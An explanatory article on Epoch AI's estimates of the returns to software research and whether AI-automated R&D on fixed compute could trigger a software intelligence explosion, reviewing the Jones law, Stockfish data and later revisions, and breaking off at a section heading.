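# Epoch AI's "Do the Returns to Software R&amp;D Point Towards a Singularity?"

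## What did Epoch AI ask, and why does the answer turn on the number one?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* is about whether AI systems that did all the research on AI software could make that software improve faster and faster without additional computers. Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in AI. The article introduces general readers to *Estimating Idea Production*, a technical paper dated 14 May 2024 by three Epoch AI researchers, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. They surveyed methods for measuring how much progress a given amount of research produces, and tried them out on the US economy, a chess engine and four other kinds of software.

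AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Companies buy more and better chips, which increases the compute (computing power) available for building and running AI. Researchers also find better training techniques, network designs and ways of writing the code, which achieve more with the same compute. Software efficiency measures this second kind of progress, and it doubles when a new method reaches an old result with half the compute. Doubling software efficiency has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and Epoch AI combines compute and software efficiency into a single quantity called "effective compute".

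Suppose AI systems take over the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. But people in a research field usually make the easy discoveries first, so further improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the outcome as depending mainly on which of these two effects is stronger. Epoch AI borrowed names for the two possible outcomes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In a "foom", each improvement in software leads the AI researchers to produce a proportionally larger one next, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the next improvement is proportionally smaller, and progress slows down.

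The fixed-compute version of the question comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson modelled how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, and Epoch AI staff wrote the model's code. Most of that work concerns software, chips and spending growing together. But Davidson also asked what would happen if only software improved once AI could match human professionals, and thought it more likely than not that progress would accelerate until total AI cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson called this a "software-only singularity" and Epoch AI a "software singularity"; a common later name is software intelligence explosion. Davidson had only a rough estimate of the returns to software research, and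 Epoch AI wanted a better one.

### The Jones law

To make the question precise, Epoch AI took an equation from the economics of growth. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy, and other economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, which for AI means the number of human-equivalent research hours that AI systems produce from a given amount of computation. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which it rises per unit of time. E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that scales the overall pace.

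The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. When software doubles in efficiency, the percentage rate of improvement for the same effort falls by half if β is 1 and by about 29% if β is 0.5. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in an earlier model.

The other exponent, λ (lambda), measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to more effort. With λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. In practice, people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, which pulls λ below 1. At 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to double the rate. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves that found fairly strong losses of this sort.

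The ratio λ/β is r, which Nicholas Bloom and other economists named the "returns to research effort" in a 2020 paper. If A grows at a constant percentage rate, the left side of the Jones law is constant, so the right side must be too, and E^λ must rise as fast as A^β. A therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. If research effort doubles every decade, then under steady growth efficiency doubles twice a decade when r is 2 and once every two decades when r is 0.5.

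In that setting, r = 1 has no special significance, because better chess programs don't increase the number of human researchers. A field with an r of 0.3 can grow steadily as long as it keeps hiring researchers. Whether r is above or below 1 becomes important only when the research produces more research effort.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let AI do all the research. Effort is then the stock of compute, c, multiplied by the research that each unit of compute yields, so E = cA. Putting cA in place of E in the Jones law and collecting the powers of A gives:

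(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is now constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. For any positive β, λ is larger than β exactly when r is larger than 1, which is why the threshold is one. At exactly r = 1, software grows exponentially, a case Epoch AI leaves aside. Doubling the number of chips would multiply the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of efficiency, but it wouldn't change the exponent λ−β, so it wouldn't affect whether the growth rate rises or falls as software improves.

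80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the condition without algebra: doubling research effort, with the number of chips constant, must at least double the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of the digital workforce is enough to produce the next one.

The same equation determines how long each doubling takes. As A goes from 2 to 4, it is always twice as large as it was at the matching point between 1 and 2 (3 rather than 1.5, for example), so its growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the first, and the same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it.

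In two hypothetical cases, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.5, and about 1.41 times as long if λ is 0.5.

| Doubling | Efficiency reached | Months taken, r = 1.5 | Months elapsed, r = 1.5 | Months taken, r = 0.5 | Months elapsed, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4× | 4.2 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
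| 3rd | 8× | 3.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| 4th | 16× | 2.1 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 0.3 | 19.8 | 135.8 | 449.0 |

In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20.5 months, at which point A becomes infinite. This growth is hyperbolic, unlike exponential growth, which is finite at every date. In the decelerating case, efficiency grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed and would eventually pass any level. But a thousandfold gain takes more than 37 years, compared with under two years in the accelerating case.

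The value of r determines whether λ−β is positive, but the speed also depends on the size of λ−β, which sets how sharply the doubling times shorten. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.5, but the difference is only 0.25. The first three doublings then take 6, 5.0 and 4.2 months, and the whole series takes about 38 months instead of 20. These values are also more plausible than a λ of 1.5, which would mean that twice as many researchers make nearly three times the progress.

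Software can still improve a lot if r is below one. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson expected the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less, because there would be enough compute to run AI researchers equal to more than ten times the existing research labour. If the first doubling takes one month, β is 1 and λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 20 months, about as soon as in the accelerating case above, and for most of that time it is more efficient than in the accelerating case.

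### What the model takes for granted

All of this depends on the equation E = cA, which holds only if AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, their part slows the rest. The Open Philanthropy report roughly estimates that once AI does half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half, but that even an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise it only about eightfold. At three quarters of tasks, the range is from four times to about sixty times. Gains of that size would transform a research field, but they are limited, and hyperbolic growth requires a feedback loop that has no limit.

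Holding compute fixed makes the threshold harder to reach than it would be in practice, since companies keep adding chips and c would grow along with A. Epoch AI describes its scenario as conservative in this respect. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues show how much a growing input can matter. They model an economy that reinvests its output in capital (machines, buildings and equipment), which in turn drives research. If α (alpha) is the exponent on capital in production, growth becomes hyperbolic once r + α exceeds 1. With α at 0.4, for example, growth would be hyperbolic for any r above 0.6.

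The assumption that progress comes from thinking alone errs in the other direction. Researchers find out what works by running experiments. These experiments use compute, and better software elsewhere may not greatly reduce the amount they need. Epoch AI concedes that, to the extent this is true, the simple model overstates the case for a software intelligence explosion.

The threshold at r = 1 also assumes that efficiency converts one for one into researchers. Inference efficiency does this directly, since halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run two. Training efficiency does not, because reducing the compute needed to build a system of a given ability doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to run it. Some of Epoch AI's data concern training, and for those the threshold is only approximate. Counting researchers may also miss improvements in their ability.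 Better software could make AI researchers more intelligent as well as more efficient to run, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI explosion might never happen* suggests that one much more intelligent system might be worth a very large number of lesser ones. A model that counted only copies would then underestimate the pace of progress.

The calculation also treats λ and β as constants, but they cannot stay constant forever. A fixed stock of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, and an hour's worth of research must take some minimum number of operations however good the software is, so A has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, no amount of effort can double A again, which in the Jones law means that β rises and r falls below one. Davidson accepted this, writing in passages that a commenter quotes under *The AI explosion might never happen* that returns would worsen before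 efficiency reached infinity and that slower doublings would follow the quicker ones. He put the chance of an accelerating phase at roughly 65%, with a median guess that it would last for two to three orders of magnitude.

Only the equation, therefore, reaches infinity, but a thousandfold gain could still arrive just as soon. In the accelerating case in the table, the first thousandfold gain takes 19.8 months, and everything from there to infinity takes less than three weeks. If returns held up until that point and then collapsed, the thousandfold gain would still arrive on the same day. If they declined gradually before then, it would arrive later. How much later depends on how r changes as software improves, which a constant r can't capture.

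## How did the authors estimate the returns, and what did they find?

To estimate r, researchers need to know how efficient a piece of software was at various dates and how much research went into it between those dates. The Jones law has three unknown constants (θ, β and λ), so one growth rate isn't enough to determine them, and random fluctuations in progress mean that even more observations are needed. Few software fields have such records. Erdil and colleagues had hundreds of observations for the chess engine Stockfish, but only one average growth rate, covering between four and 21 years, for each of four other fields.

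### The chess engine

Stockfish is an open-source program and one of the strongest chess engines. Its developers regularly measure its improvement in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 64%. More computing time also raises an engine's Elo, so one can express an improvement in the program as the extra computing time that would raise Elo by the same amount. The authors assumed that a gain of ΔElo points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔElo/142.987), so a gain of about 99 points doubles it. This gave them 255 observations of efficiency.

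They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a distributed computing platform where developers try out proposed changes to Stockfish. A major contributor to the engine had recommended this measure.

Data this frequent make it possible to separate λ from β. If λ is well above zero, the engine should improve faster in periods when developers run more tests, and if β is well above zero, the same amount of testing should bring smaller percentage gains as the engine gets better. The authors added random variation to the Jones law and used maximum likelihood, which finds the constants that make the engine's actual history most probable. The random variation had to include sudden jumps as well as small fluctuations, because efficiency jumped almost at once when the developers began to evaluate positions with a small neural network in 2020. A model without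 jumps can give biased values for β and λ from such data.

The best fit gave β = 0.476, λ = 0.392 and r = 0.825. The authors refit the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and estimated the standard error of r at 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error above the estimate, so the true value could easily be on either side. Epoch AI called the result weak evidence against a foom, provided that AI research resembles research on chess engines.

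Even at face value, these numbers imply a very gentle slowdown. Each doubling takes 2^(0.476−0.392) times as long as the one before, or about 6% longer. If AI software followed the same values and the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take about ten months, and a thousandfold gain would take 6.6 years. The same gain would take five years with steady exponential growth, and more than 37 in the hypothetical case above with r at 0.5.

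Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the amount of testing affected progress. If it had no effect (λ = 0), including testing in the model would improve the fit this much by chance only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). They then fitted the model, with and without testing, to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. The version with testing gave the later observations about 16 times the probability that the other version did. They considered this evidence weaker than they would like, and thought that a different model or additional controls could plausibly overturn it.

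Reverse causation is one reason for their caution. Developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, as they might have done once neural networks had proved useful. This could make the estimate of λ too high or too low, depending on how people respond to the prospects for progress. Economists usually deal with this by finding an "instrument", something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. The authors looked for one but found none that was both plausible and backed by enough data.

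The conversion from Elo to efficiency is also shaky. If a doubling of efficiency is worth fewer Elo points, the same rise in Elo represents more doublings for the same effort, so r rises in inverse proportion. A modest change, from 99 points per doubling to 82, would raise r to the threshold of 1.

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the engine's developers, gives a rule of 1.43 Elo points for each 1% of extra speed in long games, which matches the authors' constant. But the developers recommend the rule only for speedups below about 5%. When they gave the engine eight times as much time in long games, it gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, which would make r 1.13. In short games, the same increase added roughly 390 points, which would make r 0.62. The long games are the fairer comparison because the authors used the long-game rule.

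Extra time has also become less valuable as the engine has improved. In very fast games, 20% more time added about 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15, although another set of the developers' tests shows a smaller decline. If an Elo point represents more computing time than it used to, a fixed conversion makes recent progress look too slow, which pushes β up and r down. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty, though none of this establishes that the returns to chess research are above 1.

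Fishtest also counts experiments, whereas the model of a software intelligence explosion concerns thought. Additional AI researchers on a chess project could propose more changes, but they couldn't test them all without more computers. Test games have a fixed time limit, so a more efficient engine plays better chess but doesn't finish sooner. The figure of 0.825 therefore measures the returns to running more tests, and the returns to thinking harder could be higher or lower. Better researchers might speed up progress by choosing more promising changes, without running more tests. If they merely proposed more changes of the same quality, most of those changes would have to wait to be tested.

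### Dividing one growth rate by another

A much quicker way to estimate r, which Davidson used in the Open Philanthropy report, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, so this naive estimate is about 2.4. It is nearly three times the maximum-likelihood estimate, and is above the threshold rather than below it.

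The naive method, which divides growth in efficiency by growth in effort, is exact when both have settled into steady exponential growth. It also works fairly well if effort keeps rising and λ is large. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. For example, a team of constant size would still improve its program, and dividing by zero growth in effort would make its returns infinite. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23%. On the fitted values, that growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The naive method treats all 55% as a return on the growth in testing, although the other 36 percentage points reflect the jump in 2020 and a period when improvements were still comparatively easy to find.

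### Four fields with one growth figure each

The other four fields are:

- computer vision
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula
- linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling deliveries at the lowest cost

Erdil and colleagues took an average rate of software progress for each area from earlier papers. They measured effort by counting the different authors with papers on that area in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

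One growth rate is compatible with many combinations of β and λ, so the authors used Bayesian inference. They began with a very broad range of possible values, called a prior, and gave more weight to those that would have made the observed growth likely. Before the update, r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. A single observation narrowed that range greatly in every field.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% credible interval | Naive estimate |
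|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and SAT solvers, the model's estimated probability that r exceeds 1 is more than 75%. Epoch AI wrote that none of the four results was statistically significant, but this doesn't fit the figures for SAT solvers, whose whole interval lies above 1.

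SAT solvers also have the weakest data, however. The two-year doubling time comes from one sentence in the abstract of *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), where Fichte, Hecher and Szeider judged that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. They acknowledged that progress had been much slower than this on some kinds of SAT problem and faster on others.

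The counts of authors are no more reliable. The naive estimates imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months in computer vision, 18 months in reinforcement learning, eight years for SAT solvers and nine and a half years in linear programming. These rates depend heavily on who counts as working in the field. For computer vision, the authors counted only papers that OpenAlex also classes under deep learning, and a young speciality can grow very quickly from a small base. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and produced a higher r. For SAT solvers, underestimating growth would matter more. If effective research effort had really doubled every two years instead of eight, the naive estimate would be 1 instead of 4.17. With so little data, the authors could not test which count was best.

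Counting authors also leaves out the computers they used. Researchers who can run more experiments may make faster progress even if their number doesn't grow, and the model then attributes to the researchers gains that came partly from computing power. That would make r too high as a measure of what additional researchers achieve.

The authors warned that the choice of prior also has a large effect on the results. They set the prior for the pace of progress by treating steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency as the typical case. The naive method is correct in that case, so it isn't surprising that the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are within about 5% of the naive estimates. If a field progresses much more slowly than the prior implies, the calculation tends to attribute the slow pace to diminishing returns and produce a low r.

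The medians are therefore a weak independent check on a method that failed for chess, the one software field where the authors could compare it with a detailed record. If the naive estimates were too high by the same factor as for Stockfish, r would be between 0.5 and 0.6 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming, and about 1.4 for SAT solvers. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor in other fields, but you can't tell from a single growth rate whether a field was growing steadily or still making easy early gains.

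Even if r is above 1 in these fields, the data barely constrain the speed of any acceleration. That speed depends on the difference between λ and β, and for computer vision the 90% intervals are 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β.

The data for two of the fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the threshold. The computer vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure sample efficiency, which is how much experience a system needs to learn a task. The data for linear programming, SAT solving and chess fit the model better because they measure savings in running time, but those fields are further from modern AI. None of the five fields covers language models, but later researchers produced estimates for them.

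### The US economy as a comparison

The returns to software research look high compared with those for the economy as a whole. Economy-wide progress is usually measured by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared the growth of US total factor productivity with the number of researchers the country's spending on intellectual property could have hired. It found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

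In the version of the paper published in 2020, the economists estimated β at 3.1, assuming λ is 1, so r is about 0.32. The result is moderately sensitive to how one converts spending into researchers. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two other wage measures and got a β of 2.5 or 2.6, which raises r to about 0.4, still far below 1.

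Returns can be high outside software, though. For the density of transistors on computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2. With λ at 1, this implies an r of 5, higher than any of Epoch AI's medians for software.

Erdil and colleagues refitted the economy-wide data for 1948 to 2014 by maximum likelihood and found an r of about 0.25. But here they couldn't show that research effort had any effect on productivity (p = 0.13). In six of their 100 refits λ came out negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily (their correlation was 0.974) that the 67 annual observations were worth only about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. An r of 0.25 is a reasonable estimate of the returns to research if you already believe that researchers drive productivity growth. But the data give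 little support to that belief, so the contrast between software and the rest of the economy is less secure than the two sets of estimates make it look.

### The authors' conclusion

Epoch AI gave more weight to Stockfish than to the other four fields because Stockfish had the best data. Taking all five together, Epoch AI still considered it "very plausible" that the returns to software research are greater than one.

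Epoch AI did not regard its estimates as strong evidence for a software singularity, partly because they were so uncertain and partly because past software progress may have depended on better hardware. Hardware and software have advanced at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which make software more efficient. If that is right, software progress could become harder once compute stopped growing, even if the historical value of r was above 1. Epoch AI concluded that its findings were consistent with a software singularity, but that this dependence on hardware could prevent one. It thought accelerating growth was likely if AI could automate research while compute also increased.

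## How have later researchers used and revised the estimates?

Most later work started from one of Epoch AI's five figures, the median r of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered this figure more relevant to cutting-edge AI than the other four. But it describes how quickly the compute needed to train image-recognition systems fell while the supply of compute was growing. A software intelligence explosion would draw on every kind of software improvement, with the supply of compute fixed. Researchers have therefore adjusted the figure up and down, and some have made new estimates for language models.

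### Adjusting the figure for computer vision

In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson first raised the estimate of r, for two reasons. Companies keep improving AI systems after the main training run, for example by training them further on particular tasks or writing programs that let them use tools. These gains multiply those from better training, and Eth and Davidson thought they might raise r by up to a factor of two. New software also lets AI do things no earlier system could, which measures of efficiency largely miss. Eth and Davidson thought this could plausibly double r again, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

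They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute would be fixed. Researchers would have less room for new experiments and would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware had made available. The starting figure of 1.4 comes from a statistical estimate, but the two upward factors and the final halving are judgements. The resulting range runs from about half the threshold to about twice it.

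Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
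| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | A slower estimate of progress in image recognition, from OpenAI |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A rough guess at how far software is from its limits |

The first adjustment matters most. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable system with the same chips, and Davidson and Houlden had to estimate how many doublings in the number of AI researchers that improvement would be worth. Their estimate was about 1.7 based on the machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 based on the productivity studies. They put more weight on the experiments but chose 2. The same calculations give 1.02 with a value of 1.7, almost exactly on the threshold, and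 1.5 with a value of 2.5.

The step with the most data also has problems. OpenAI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to OpenAI's method, which tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance and so left out discoveries that work only on larger hardware. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so the difference in periods may explain some of the gap.

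After five adjustments, r was close to its starting value but more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden gave it a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it exceeds 1. They combined this with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research (eightfold in the median case) and how far software could improve. In their simulations, software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

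### Acting on an inconclusive result

Epoch AI condensed the estimates for the five fields into a single default r of about 1.25 for *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could affect the economy. That is lower than the mean (about 1.7) and median (1.44) of the five central estimates. With λ at 0.4, an r of 1.25 gives a β of 0.32. If AI did all the research on fixed compute, each doubling would then take about 5% less time than the one before. *GATE* allows for about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on 0.32, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4, nearly the same spread that Davidson and Houlden chose.

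Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study to date of the returns to software research. It reports that their results were inconclusive and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching human level. It still treats runaway progress as a possibility that safety plans must allow for.

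Forethought argues more explicitly that companies and governments should prepare for an acceleration in progress unless they can rule it out, because clear signs of one might come too late for them to respond. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, test whether new systems can automate AI research, and commit not to exceed a set rate of AI-driven progress without precautions in place. This argument requires only a substantial chance that r is above 1, which every range so far allows for. The case is weaker for measures with greater downsides, such as slowing development, where it matters more whether the chance is 20% or 60%.

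### New estimates for language models

In 2025, Anson Ho, one of the original paper's three authors, and Parker Whitfill estimated r again for Epoch AI. They used much the same Bayesian method and added language models, the field closest to the systems that might automate AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9.

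For computer vision, r was 1.26, a little lower than in the original study, with a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71. For language models, r was 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Of the three fields, only language models have an interval entirely above the threshold.

Accounts differ on how Ho and Whitfill measured research effort. They say they counted published papers in each field, but also that they followed earlier work, which counted authors. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. If the average researcher had begun to publish more, the number of papers would have grown faster than the number of authors, so counting papers would give a lower estimate of r.

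A count of language papers leaves out relevant research in other fields. For example, most modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network, and that idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. Leaving out this work doesn't affect r if effort in the neighbouring fields grows at the same rate, because r depends only on growth rates. But suppose that language research doubles every year, that half of the relevant work happens in fields where research doubles every two years, and that software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. Language papers alone would give an r of 1.5, while counting all the relevant work would give about 2.

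Ho and Whitfill thought academic research had probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, so a broader measure of effort might well raise r. But counting whole neighbouring fields isn't a good solution, because much of their work has nothing to do with language models. The later study also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, as the original did, so its intervals share many of the same weaknesses.

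### How fast would progress become?

Chan and colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

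Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. For the first doubling they assumed 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The total is therefore:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start, and progress that takes a year at the current pace would take about five weeks.

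The 17-month figure depends heavily on both λ and r. A λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with the duplication of work in most research, and Davidson and Houlden assume only 0.6. With that λ and the same r, λ−β falls to about 0.17, and progress takes 20 doublings and about 37 months to become ten times as fast. Those doublings would make software about a million times more efficient, and it might approach its physical limits before then.

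However, human researchers have achieved the 4.5-month doubling time with some help from AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as existing systems. If full automation initially sped up research eightfold, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling would take about 17 days.

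Chan and colleagues also give several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates could be too high because, as Epoch AI had already pointed out, past software progress may have depended on growing compute. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

The figure could be too low because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and may undervalue more capable AI researchers. Economists have also tested the Jones law mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not hold for a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in months. Chan and colleagues don't try to measure these biases, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

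### How far had automation come by 2026?

All these projections start from the point at which AI does all the research. In 2026, AI was doing a fast-growing share of that research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only high-level human supervision, grew from 1% to 26%. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

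Spending shows how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete, although those tasks take people hours or days.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this help was already enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in compute or human labour. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

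- the returns to research, which is r with compute for experiments counted as part of research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale)

If the product is above 1, each gain in efficiency improves AI's abilities enough to produce a proportionally larger gain next time, so progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, and estimated the third at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, the second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

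To see how close AI progress was to sustaining its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. On these numbers, self-sustaining acceleration would have required at least a ninefold gain, and they consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. They concluded that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that each new point was probably adding more to productivity than the last. Recent gains per point could be much larger than the 16-point average.

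This conclusion is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 8% per point, and the 9% would be enough. The substitution is imperfect because Ho and Whitfill counted only publications as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also counted compute. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

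An acceleration might also be short-lived or confined to a few areas. Suppose the cost of training a model has two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI cut that part to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than others. They also think progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

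### Efficiency and ability as separate conditions

The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which divides software progress into AI becoming more efficient at research tasks it already does and AI learning to do tasks that previously only people could do. Each part has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would hold back progress, and if it only learned new tasks, companies would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them.

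Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for new tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for people.

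Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86). This is the naive method, which gave far too high a figure for Stockfish. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to set r at 1. The records for AI companies are too short to show whether growth has been steady enough for the method to work.

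The efficiency figure at least starts from the right kind of efficiency, that of running models. Tadepalli gives most weight to a measure of how much less compute it takes to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This measure alone would give returns of about 1.36. But it comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three lower estimates of the rate of progress in training.

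Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations drew their inputs from ranges meant to cover the published estimates, and the data are too noisy and too focused on past AI development to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

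## Could a fixed supply of computing power stop the acceleration?

Epoch AI warned that past software progress may have depended on growing compute. If the stock of chips were fixed, the extent to which this held AI researchers back would depend first on whether they could make up for the shortage by thinking harder.

### When labour can replace compute

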